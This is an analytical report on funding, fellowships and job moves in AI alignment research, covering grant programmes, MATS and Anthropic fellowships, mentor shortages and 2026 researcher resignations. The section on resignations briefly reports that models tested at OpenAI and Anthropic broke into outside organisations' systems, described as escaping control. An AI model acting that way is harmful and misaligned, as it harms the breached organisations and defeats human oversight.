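Many people accept less money for work they value, but ordinary pay data can hide this because the best scientists may get both the highest salaries and the most freedom. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compares several job offers made to the same person, so differences in ability cannot explain the differences in pay. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), list this study with his own as work on scientists' preferences and the costs of changing direction.

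Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists received as they finished their postdocs. Employers that let them pursue and publish their own research tended to offer lower salaries, even among jobs outside universities. The pattern disappeared when he did not compare offers made to the same person. The main limitation is that the sample included only biologists with more than one offer, at an early stage of their careers. They had no unvested shares to lose, and the gaps between their offers were small by the standards of AI.

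Offering researchers more freedom may not help lower-paying employers as clearly in alignment as it did in biology. A nonprofit can let researchers publish work that a lab would keep private, but they may lose access to the lab's models and computing power. Someone who cares mainly about doing good research could reasonably choose either.

Stern's method could also show whether safety researchers at frontier labs accept lower pay than they could get elsewhere in the same company, which the published salaries cannot show. Someone would need to survey candidates who held offers from both a safety team and a product team, and ask for the full value of each offer, including shares. With enough replies, the difference between the two offers would show how much pay people give up to work on safety. Adding offers from nonprofits would show how much more they give up to leave the labs.

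### The estimates side by side

| Study | People studied | Kind of funding | Result | Who responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | US biomedical scientists | Grants for chosen topics | About $4M for a 30% change of direction; effect of winning fades after 4–5 years | Mostly scientists already close to the topic |
| Brunt and colleagues | Inventors of farm machinery, 1839–1939 | Prizes announced in advance | 7% more entrants for twice the money, 12% more for each extra medal | Inventors in the target category, with no sign of switching from others |
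| Kay, as summarised by Challenge Works | Teams in two space contests | Prizes announced in advance | Spending ten times the prize money | Many teams from outside the field |
| Jin and colleagues | Scientists in 19 disciplines | Recognition prizes | 37% more new entrants after ten years | Nearly half were publishing for the first time |
| Borjas and Doran, as reported by Agarwal and colleagues | Fields medallists | Recognition prize | Fewer papers, more new topics | The winners themselves |
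| Stern | Biologists finishing postdocs | Salaries | Lower offers from employers that allow more scientific freedom | People choosing their next job |

The studies measure different things, so their percentages cannot be used to rank kinds of funding. They suggest that modest increases in money have little effect on what people work on. The Royal Agricultural Society attracted few extra entrants when it doubled its prize money, and the NIH's usual grants were too small to compensate most scientists for a moderate change of subject. Medals and reputation had more effect in several of these studies, although they also helped inventors find customers and academics advance their careers. An alignment prize would have the same appeal only if future employers or funders valued it.

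Open contests and recognition prizes have the best record of bringing in newcomers. The contests Kay studied attracted teams from other fields, and the prizewinning topics Jin and colleagues studied attracted people who were just starting to publish. Targeted grants mostly reward people already close to the subject, but the NIH's grant winners did change some of their work while they had the money. Alignment prizes have so far mostly rewarded people already in the field or moving into it. They may have lacked the publicity of the space contests and the prestige of established science prizes, and the teams Kay studied also had a market to aim for.

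Many of the people who responded already had to make a choice, such as a first research topic or a job after a postdoc. Established scientists also joined prizewinning topics in larger numbers, but academics can write a paper on a new subject without resigning, which lab employees often cannot do. These studies therefore give more support to funding alignment research by students, postdocs and academics than to using the same money to draw staff out of frontier labs.

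## Grants and fellowships for alignment research: who applied and where they went

Many grants and fellowships for alignment research already go to students and academics. A grant usually pays an established group for a project, while a fellowship pays a newcomer to work with an experienced researcher for a few months. Lab engineers can apply to some of these programmes, but the terms and published records contain little evidence that many do.

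### Grants for research projects

In late 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, set up a $10M fund for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers $100,000 to $2M each, enough for at most 100 grants. A graduate student could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. OpenAI asked grantees only to send a brief email each quarter and make their results public. These were easy terms for a professor who wanted to try a new subject while keeping a university post. A company engineer could apply as an individual, but would probably have had to resign to accept a grant.

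Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended about $15.7M for an earlier set of alignment projects using deep learning. The recipients include researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Toronto and New York University. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also fund outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which has over $10M and chose one round of projects from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

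The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that its Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1M and averaged about £450,000. OpenAI contributed £5.6M to the programme.

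In its call for proposals, AISI said it would need experts from many fields who might never have considered alignment. Some of its grantees fit that description better than others. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. If they would otherwise have written about markets, the grant has brought two senior people into alignment at least part-time. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was already working on safe AI. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a training method that Silverstein helped develop, and Ganguli was on Open Philanthropy's earlier list of alignment grantees. Myers found that targeted grants mostly attract scientists already close to the topic, so many of AISI's grantees are likely to resemble LawZero and the Stanford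 researchers. AISI chose these examples to show the range of its projects, so they are not a representative sample.

AISI received more than 13 applications for every grant, so it was shorter of money than of applicants. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports similar competition in a neighbouring programme, which received over 300 applications for 20 grants. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round of the Alignment Project, but AISI now thinks a similar programme is unlikely this year. Academics who need a year to plan a change of subject cannot easily rely on such irregular funding.

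AISI also runs a Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits. It requires that the research would not happen without the money, but applicants have an obvious reason to say that they meet this condition.

### Fellowships for newcomers

The best-documented fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which places people with mentors from labs, nonprofits and government. It lasts 12 weeks and provides a $15,000 stipend, plus housing, meals and travel. About three-quarters of fellows continue for another six to twelve months with full funding.

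Anthropic's fellowship began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Fellows receive $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 in total, which is much more than MATS pays but far below a lab researcher's salary. Anthropic says over 65% of all fellows have published work from the fellowship. In one earlier cohort, over 80% produced papers, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

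| Programme | Payment and length | Applicants and awards | Whom it attracts or seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $100,000–2M; students $150,000 for a year | $10M in total | Academic labs, nonprofits, individuals, graduate students |
| AISI's Alignment Project | £50,000–1M | over 800 applications, 60 grants | Researchers from many disciplines |
| MATS, summer 2026 | $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus living costs and up to $12,000 of computing | 2,203 applications, 126 offers | Newcomers, many of them students or recent graduates |
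| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month of computing | over 200 fellows since early 2025 | People from quantitative fields, with or without a PhD |

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes the selection for summer 2026. Automated screening and scoring reduced the 2,203 applicants to 804, who then applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 and put 63 on a waiting list. Competition has increased quickly; three cohorts earlier, only 878 people completed applications.

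Funding for AI safety talent programmes is growing. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit, reports that Kairos, which runs programmes for people entering the field, has raised $50M. MATS planned three cohorts for the year instead of two.

### Few signs of people leaving mainstream AI jobs

In the winter of 2023–24, 48% of MATS fellows were still studying for a degree, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. So at most about half could have come from full-time jobs of any kind, including software jobs outside AI and jobs at other safety groups. In January 2026 Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the median fellow was 27, about 20% had no bachelor's degree and about 15% already had a PhD.

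MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share of applicants with doctorates rising from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then falling to 8% in summer 2026. Much of the apparent fall may come from missing data, because the education categories for that summer add up to only 75% of applicants, compared with roughly 100% in the earlier cohorts. Anthropic lists physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity among its successful fellows' backgrounds. None of these figures shows how many people had left a mainstream AI job.

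MATS's selection also favours people with some connection to safety research. According to MATS (2026), a reference from an AI safety organisation was the strongest kind in the summer 2026 selection. Someone straight from an AI company's product team is unlikely to have one. Kidd advised applicants to take an introductory safety course, build their own projects and consider other fellowships first. An engineer could do much of this in the evenings, but it is easier for a student with a free summer.

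Kidd said MATS was considering a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. This might suit experienced people at AI companies better than a 12-week fellowship, depending on the pay.

### What MATS alumni report

Kidd said that 80% of MATS's 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, though he added that some were independent researchers living on grants. The Long-Term Future Fund makes such grants, supporting individuals as well as organisations. In its call for applicants, MATS gave the 80% figure only for people who had finished before 2025. It also said that 10% had co-founded active AI safety start-ups.

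The MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 is more detailed but not very reliable. It had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that successful alumni who had stayed in touch were more likely to answer. If MATS sent it to all 446 people, about 28% replied, so the results could be far from the true figures. For example, if 90% of respondents but only half of non-respondents worked in safety, the overall share would be 61%.

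MATS analysed 106 of the respondents by cohort. Nearly two-thirds had published something since the programme and about 46% had received further funding. The two latest cohorts had published less, but their members had only just finished the programme or were still in its extension.

The survey cannot show how many alumni the labs hired. MATS's percentages imply that 86 of the 106 worked at a frontier lab and 101 at an AI safety organisation. Some jobs could count as both, but 86 is nearly as many as the 90 technical safety staff at all AI companies in the 2025 field count. MATS's commentary on the same data puts 50–80% or more of respondents at safety nonprofits or safety companies. The lab figures are probably wrong because MATS misclassified the answers.

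Respondents also said how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. MATS's commentary nevertheless says that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, which is true if one adds the other three answers together. Those three may help someone get hired without making the person a better researcher.

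These answers do not show what respondents would have done without MATS. Thomas Larsen, an alumnus now at the AI Futures Project, said in a testimonial that Longterm Wiki reproduces that he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical approach to alignment, on his own. By his account, he was already on his way into the field, but he thought MATS had helped him learn more than three times as fast.

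### Measuring what a fellowship adds

Suppose 80 of 100 fellows work in safety a year after a programme. If 50 of them would have done so anyway, the programme has added 30 people. A survey of alumni can count the 80 but can't establish how many would have worked in safety without the programme. Fellows may also give the programme too much credit, because they know what it did for them but can only guess what else they would have found. Those who got nothing from it are the least likely to reply.

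*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* looked at how 17 programmes measured their results. None had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants, and those that discussed what would have happened without the programme relied on asking participants. Its author estimated that funders had spent at least $70M on such programmes. Kairos's $50M followed what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. The author also noted that most of these programmes are small and have no staff trained in evaluation.

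Kidd argues that many applicants whom MATS rejects are very good researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who cannot find anything better. He thinks that without MATS they would be applying for grants, moving to a research hub and hoping that a mentor answers their emails. This is evidence that MATS gives people something they could not easily get elsewhere. But if the rejected applicants are that good, many of them may enter the field anyway, and many of the fellows might have done so without MATS.

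Following up rejected applicants would help to show whether the MATS fellowship improves people's later careers. A fair comparison would be between applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed out, since they should be similar in ability and motivation. If the first group did much better afterwards, the fellowship would be the most likely reason. Comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected would be misleading, because the accepted group was stronger from the start.

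MATS could better estimate its effect on fellows by comparing the lowest-ranked people with offers to the 63 on the waiting list than by comparing applicants just above and below the score needed to reach the mentors. Mentors almost never ranked the lowest-scoring applicants who reached them, so very few people on either side of that cutoff received a place. Mentors' rankings are partly a matter of chance, which makes the offer and waiting-list groups more comparable. In three recent cohorts, information from the applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Scores on a coding test helped to predict who got in but not how well mentors rated them.

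One cohort would give only a rough answer. If 80% of 63 fellows and 60% of the 63 people on the waiting list later worked in safety, the difference of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Combining three similar cohorts would reduce the margin to about nine points. MATS could also choose at random between applicants whom a mentor considered equally good, which would remove any remaining difference in ability between the groups. Researchers could look up both groups' jobs on public profiles instead of relying on disappointed applicants to answer a survey.

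This would still measure only MATS's advantage over the alternatives. Many rejected applicants will join other fellowships, so MATS could appear to add little even if fellowships as a whole add a lot. The comparison can also overstate a programme's effect. If an employer has one vacancy and a fellow gets it instead of someone on the waiting list, the fellow's group does better but the field has the same number of researchers. The survey answers about CVs and references suggest that some of MATS's effect may come from helping fellows get jobs that other applicants would have filled.

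AISI could compare the 60 teams it funded with the 41 it shortlisted but rejected. Myers used a similar comparison in biomedicine. Most academics publish their work, so AISI could check whether the rejected teams moved into alignment anyway, and whether the funded teams stayed in it after spending the money.

### When labs hire the people whom funders trained

Critics can argue that charities pay to train researchers whom frontier labs then hire, and the labs do recruit from fellowships. More than 35% of fellows from Anthropic's past cohorts joined the company to work full time on safety. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) reported that 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received job offers. If the 35% rate held for all 200 fellows, about 70 would join Anthropic, more than the 40 technical safety staff it had in the 2025 field count.

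Anthropic pays for this training itself, so the complaint applies better to MATS. MATS says donations from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy make its programmes possible. According to MATS, mentors in winter 2023–24 thought 41% of the 56 fellows they assessed could get a job offer from a lab's safety team.

The usual defence of spending charitable money to train people who then join AI companies is that lab safety jobs are alignment work too. If a physicist joins MATS and then Anthropic's alignment team, the field gains a researcher even though a rich company benefits. This argument is convincing if the lab could not otherwise have filled the job. Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, which suggests it had room for more good people. But if a lab has already decided how many safety staff to employ, training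 one candidate may only change who gets the job. In its interviews with employers, MATS found that some large organisations could have managed more staff but had internal limits on hiring.

Some safety staff at AI labs investigate new methods, while others build known methods into products without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. MATS found that labs mostly fill the second kind of job with their existing engineers, who know the company's systems. Some of these transfers may bring people from mainstream work into safety without outside funding. Fellows have a better chance of getting the research jobs.

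Safety research can also help a lab build more capable products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came partly from safety researchers and helped make ChatGPT possible. Kidd was undecided whether it had unnecessarily advanced AI capabilities. He thought that someone else would soon have developed it and that it had opened up promising approaches to alignment.

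Another worry is that people who enter through a safety programme may take mainstream AI jobs rather than safety ones. Anthropic's figure of 35% counts only those who joined to work on safety. But the programme has broadened. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in machine-learning systems and performance and in reinforcement learning, as well as tracks in safety and security. Jobs in the first two areas could easily involve building more capable models. If future figures combine all the tracks, they will be a less useful measure of the supply of safety researchers.

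Whether a programme that sends people into both safety and mainstream AI work does more good than harm depends on how many people enter each field because of it. In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 fellows entered safety because of the programme. If another 10 took mainstream AI jobs they would not otherwise have got, the programme would be worthwhile unless an extra mainstream researcher did at least three times as much harm as an extra safety researcher did good. People disagree about that ratio far more than about the number of alumni, so better surveys alone would not end the argument.

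### Too few people to supervise newcomers

Funding may not be enough to get newcomers who want to work in alignment into jobs. At the end of 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them focused on technical safety. It found that many promising junior researchers were entering the field, but there were too few senior people to supervise them. Because each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, organisations with money still had to turn people away, and they preferred experienced candidates who could choose their own research questions.

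A shortage of supervisors can look like a shortage of talent. Kidd said hiring managers told him they had money and clear needs, but applicants did not meet their standards. He explained that a new employee in a growing organisation has to be good enough to justify the extra management and may soon have to manage others. He believed one manager in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them. METR's difficulty hiring at salaries of up to $503,000 may have a similar cause.

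Recruiting more newcomers will make the shortage worse unless the number of supervisors grows too. Kidd put the field's growth at about 25% a year and the growth in MATS applications at 40–70%. If applications rise by 50% a year, the number of applicants per researcher will double in less than four years. MATS already uses about 100 mentors per cohort, equal to a sixth of the 2025 technical safety workforce, although some mentors work on policy.

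AI tools may not ease the competition for researchers. MATS's interviewees said senior engineers got more out of coding tools than junior ones because they noticed when the generated code was badly designed. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Newcomers may then need better judgment to be useful to an employer, but have less of the routine work that now helps people develop it.

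Some interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let employers assess four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship but would produce less research. Others wanted mentors to write standard evaluations of fellows, because academic references rarely distinguish one good student from another. Both ideas would help employers choose better, but neither would give them more time to supervise.

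Dedicated research managers could help more directly by taking over some of the management of people and projects. MATS employs such managers alongside its mentors, and Kidd said that organisations of 10 to 30 people wanted them more than any other staff. Alumni who start organisations also create jobs, though they may compete for the same senior staff. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field can grow without losing quality if funders keep high standards for grants and advanced programmes. High standards also leave more newcomers without a place.

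Grants to professors partly avoid the shortage of mentors, because professors already supervise students. This is a good reason to fund university groups, even if some of them relabel existing work as alignment research. These groups may still need advice from alignment specialists, whose time is scarce. AISI, for example, offered grantees regular contact with one of its own researchers.

The shortage also strengthens the case for recruiting a few senior people from mainstream AI. Suppose a funder pays a senior lab researcher $1M a year, matching what a typical lab researcher earns, to supervise four juniors who would otherwise have no supervisor. Each junior earns $150,000, which is within the range of around $100,000 to $170,000 that Kidd gave for research scientists at FAR AI, a safety nonprofit. The five salaries come to $1.6M, or $320,000 per researcher. That is less than the middle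 of METR's advertised range. This arrangement works only if the senior researcher can supervise alignment work well, and someone new to the subject might need a year or more to learn how.

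## Observed job moves between labs, nonprofits and universities

Most of the documented moves by experienced safety researchers are into labs or from one lab to another, and many are to Anthropic. A senior researcher who left the labs to supervise alignment work elsewhere would be making a less common move.

### Experienced safety researchers at Anthropic

In a 2026 online discussion about how many capable people METR had absorbed, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, compared METR with Anthropic by naming 30 people at Anthropic who had years of experience in technical safety. Of these, 21, including Jan Leike, had worked for several years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The other nine, such as Evan Hubinger and Sam Bowman, had worked full time on safety at universities or nonprofits. Barnes wrote the list from memory and expected about two mistakes. She thought there were probably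 as many others whom she was unsure about or who fitted less clearly.

Another participant agreed with her and called Anthropic's effect on the supply of technical safety talent massively negative. They thought DeepMind's effect had been moderately negative, partly offset by many researchers' preference for living in London.

The list supports a weaker conclusion than "massively negative". Most of the 21 were already at labs, so Anthropic did not take them from nonprofits or universities. It also did not hire all of them away from a rival, since former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Some of the 21 might have gone to nonprofits if Anthropic had not existed, but nobody knows how many.

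The nine who came from universities and nonprofits are a clearer loss to those employers. They equal less than 2% of the roughly 510 technical safety staff outside AI companies in the 2025 field count. But they were experienced, and many nonprofits can't take on newcomers because they are short of experienced people. If each of the nine would otherwise have supervised four juniors, their moves affected 45 positions including their own, or about 9% of that workforce.

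The true number from outside the labs may also be higher than nine, because Barnes grouped people by experience rather than by last employer. METR's staff profile *Daniel Ziegler* shows that Ziegler spent three years at OpenAI, then two at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and later led METR's research on AI agents. Barnes counted him among those with OpenAI or DeepMind experience, although he had since worked at two nonprofits.

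Past experience in safety doesn't show what someone works on now. Nick Joseph, who was once on OpenAI's safety team, heads pretraining at Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic*. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is central to making models more capable. A researcher who joins a lab to work on safety can therefore end up in a mainstream AI job without leaving the company.

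Barnes made her list while defending METR's hiring. She had claimed that only two or three of its employees had held full-time jobs in technical safety before they joined. A critic replied by naming 14 people, including Barnes, who had been around the field for years and would probably have worked on another safety project otherwise. Barnes conceded that her wording had overstated the case but disputed many of the examples. METR had hired one of the 14 partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science and another straight after his first degree. Others had been making grants or doing non-technical work.

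Barnes counted people who had left a full-time technical safety job, which measures how many staff other employers lost to METR, but the critic counted people who would have done safety work anyway, which comes closer to measuring whether METR added people to the field. The doctoral student had already held a summer fellowship at MIRI, so he might well have entered the field without METR. Barnes said she keeps track of this when hiring because she does not want to pull people away from other good work. Few employers in the field are known to do the same.

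### Engineers moving between labs

The only figures for moves between labs cover a much broader group than alignment researchers. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse, and that for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to Nolan.

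SignalFire is an investor whose figures cover engineers of every kind, so an engineer's move from OpenAI's product team to Anthropic's counts as much as Leike's move. The product engineer's move adds nobody to alignment research. It also fits none of the five outcomes set out at the start, which all begin with someone taking money for alignment work.

Company size may also explain part of the ratios. If one company has 3,000 engineers, another has 1,000, and everyone has the same 2% chance of moving to the other company, 60 people will go one way and 20 the other, a ratio of 3 to 1 even though nobody prefers either employer. A fast-growing company also has more vacancies to fill. Ratios of 8 and 11 to 1 are large enough that Anthropic probably was more attractive, but they do not show why.

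In 2025 the usual explanation was culture. SignalFire credited Anthropic's openness to debate and the freedom it gave researchers. Nolan also credited Anthropic's commitment to safety, and cited Leike, who had criticised OpenAI when he left for favouring "shiny products" over safety.

A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried that new recruits were coming for the money and not the mission, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. This second-hand remark cannot show how many recruits came for the pay. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* recounts the engineer Gergely Orosz's answer that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab. Both explanations could be right for different years, since people who joined when the shares were worth little had more reason to care about the mission than people who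 joined shortly before a listing.

Axios reported that some researchers also fear AI systems will soon automate much of their work, so they want to earn as much as possible while their skills are scarce. This makes a grant less attractive than the break-even calculation suggests. Someone who expects only three more years of very high pay would give up a third of it by spending one of those years on alignment at a much lower salary.

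High pay does not reliably keep researchers from leaving. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. Researchers told Axios that they also cared about computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Nonprofits can usually offer only the last of these.

Labs can offer staff more money to stay. When OpenAI staff considered joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI offered some of them bonuses of more than $2M and at least $20M in additional shares, according to a Reuters report that Nolan cites. There is no public record of a lab making such an offer to keep someone from joining a nonprofit, perhaps because nonprofits have rarely tried to hire the people labs most fear losing.

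### Academics leaving for industry

Universities also lose AI researchers to companies. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite a 2025 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who modelled careers using data from nearly seven million papers. The study found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as researchers with ten years' experience and average citations.

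The study compares young stars with average veterans, two very different groups, so its result does not mean that most young academics leave. If an average veteran had a 0.1% chance of leaving in a given year, a young star would have a 10% chance. The study covers AI researchers in general and does not show how many of them worked on alignment or how many moved to a lab safety job.

Even so, it suggests that grants can keep researchers at universities, an effect that a count of departures from labs would not show. Suppose a funder supports ten young professors, each with a 10% chance of leaving for a company each year. If the grants halve that chance, the funder keeps, on average, one professor at a university every two years. Some of the people it keeps would otherwise have taken mainstream AI jobs, and none of them has to resign or give up shares.

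Schneier and Sanders advise universities to compete on intellectual freedom and public purpose instead of salaries. They cite evidence that industrial research jobs that allow publication pay about 20% less than those that don't. Stern's study of biologists also found lower pay in such jobs. But that difference is small compared with the gap between professors' and lab researchers' pay.

### Researchers who left the labs in 2026

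In September 2026, four researchers publicly explained why they had left Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They wrote after several security incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations.

Of the four, only Jacob Coxon came from work on making models more capable. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He chose Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. In his resignation post, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and called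 for more coordination between labs, possibly including a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which may have made it easier to give up the Anthropic shares, as the theory about wealth and risk would predict. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to skip steps in overseeing its models. The interview mentions no grant, prize or new job in alignment.

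Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety. He wanted at least to stop progress from getting faster, and he doubted that governments would act while outsiders could not see what was happening inside the companies. At METR he hoped to show that independent checks are possible. He did not mention pay. He cited the summer's incidents as warnings but focused mainly on what companies might soon build.

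Josh Engels left DeepMind's artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety team for METR about a week before Benton moved. Engels wrote that he had enjoyed his work and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he chose METR because the stakes were so high, as Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* reports. He planned to study where misalignment comes from in training and whether current remedies are good enough, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026).

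Engels's case is the most informative about money because he refused other offers. METR grants no shares, so he probably turned down a good deal of money, though nobody has published the amounts. METR's salary may still have mattered, because someone willing to give up shares for a job he believes in may be unable or unwilling to take it at $60,000 a year. Engels's statement doesn't show whether he would have joined METR for half the pay.

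Bilal Chughtai worked on safety and alignment at DeepMind. He resigned because he thought AI might kill everyone and that capabilities were improving much faster than anyone's understanding of alignment, according to Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as an example of systems escaping control. *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post* (Wu, 2026) reports that his LinkedIn profile lists a job at BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety. If he teaches there instead of doing research, the field has one fewer researcher for now, but his students may more than replace him.

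Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, may also be joining METR, though this is unconfirmed. He described himself in June as chief scientist at Redwood Research, so the move would not take anyone out of a lab.

### A move from METR to OpenAI

METR loses people to the labs too. Thomas Kwa left for OpenAI in 2026 after about 1.7 years at METR, where he had worked on its widely cited chart of how long a task AI systems can complete. He wanted to find out whether AI systems were close to improving themselves without human help, and thought he could model this better with OpenAI's internal data. He still believed the average research engineer could do more good at METR than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

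Kwa declined to discuss his finances publicly but said that money was not the largest factor. He could imagine giving up pay if his OpenAI shares kept him out of a much more useful job, such as one at the US government's centre for testing AI, but he would not do so by default. His answer is more candid than most public explanations, and it does not rule out pay as a factor.

Several acquaintances urged Kwa to quit, arguing that a better model of self-improvement would mainly help OpenAI speed it up. One considered this worse than working on self-improvement directly. Kwa accepted that his work could easily do more harm than good, and said he would probably resign or transfer if his team could not publish something meaningful within four to six months. His subject has hardly changed, so whether he moved between safety employers or left safety for something close to a mainstream AI job depends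 on whether he or his critics are right about the work.

Another reader concluded that if a job at METR is a good way to get hired by a lab, METR's staff have a reason to produce work that labs like. Funders of independent evaluation would then have a reason to care where evaluators go next as well as where they come from.

### The moves sorted by outcome

| Person | Move | Work before | Outcome | Main reason given |
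|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic | Safety | Between safety employers | OpenAI put products before safety |
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic | Pretraining | Left a mainstream AI job, but with no known move into alignment | Labs are racing towards AI they may not control |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic to METR | Safety | Between safety employers | The public needs independent checks |
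| Josh Engels | DeepMind to METR | Safety | Between safety employers | The stakes are very high |
| Bilal Chughtai | DeepMind to BlueDot Impact | Safety | Between safety employers, possibly out of research | Alignment is falling behind capabilities |
| Thomas Kwa | METR to OpenAI | Evaluation | Between safety employers, or out of safety if his critics are right | Access to OpenAI's data |

None of these people is known to have left a mainstream AI job because a funder paid for alignment research. Coxon left such a job but had no known offer of alignment work. If the nine people on Barnes's list who came from nonprofits and universities still work on safety at Anthropic, they also moved between safety employers.

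Ziegler's move is the closest to the one funders hope for. He helped build GPT-3, an early large language model, before he went to Redwood Research to work on alignment. But he also worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which came partly from safety research, and Barnes counted him as a safety researcher at OpenAI. Aaronson, who was hired by a lab, is still the clearest example of someone who entered from outside AI.

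Job moves cannot show how common the two remaining outcomes are. A professor who relabels an existing project keeps the same post, as does someone who accepts a grant for work already planned.

No one in the table gave money as the main reason for moving. The people who left labs described their beliefs about where AI development is heading and cited the summer's incidents as evidence. The incidents may still have affected when they left. Engels and Benton both resigned within about six weeks of the first disclosures, but people often take longer than that to arrange a new job, so they may have decided to leave before the disclosures.

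### Why public resignations mislead

Much of the apparent wave of resignations was people publicly explaining earlier departures. Benton had already left and planned to write about his decision later, but Coxon's post made him want to say more at once. Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the day after he published it. Engels explained his departure three days later, about three weeks after leaving DeepMind. Both men would have moved to METR without Coxon's post, but the public might know little about their reasons.

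News reports also over-represent people who leave out of conviction. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) places Benton in a growing list of researchers who left AI companies after raising concerns about safety, governance or the direction of the technology. Such a list includes only people who voiced concerns. An engineer who leaves for better pay, a shorter commute or a long rest has little reason to announce it, and few newspapers would report it.

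Ordinary turnover is far larger than the number of public resignations. If a company with 5,000 employees loses 10% of them a year, 500 people leave, and four public resignations are less than 1% of the total. The other 496 may or may not include people who went to alignment nonprofits without announcing it.

Stated reasons are also less reliable than choices. People who move to nonprofits look better if they cite concern for humanity's future than if they cite a generous salary, and people who move to labs have the same motive to play down their shares. Leaving cost Coxon money and Engels had other offers, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible. But such choices show only that a person cared enough about something else, and pay may still have influenced the decision. Mills contrasts Coxon with earlier leavers who had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received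 their shares. They may have been able to afford to leave on principle only after they had been well paid.

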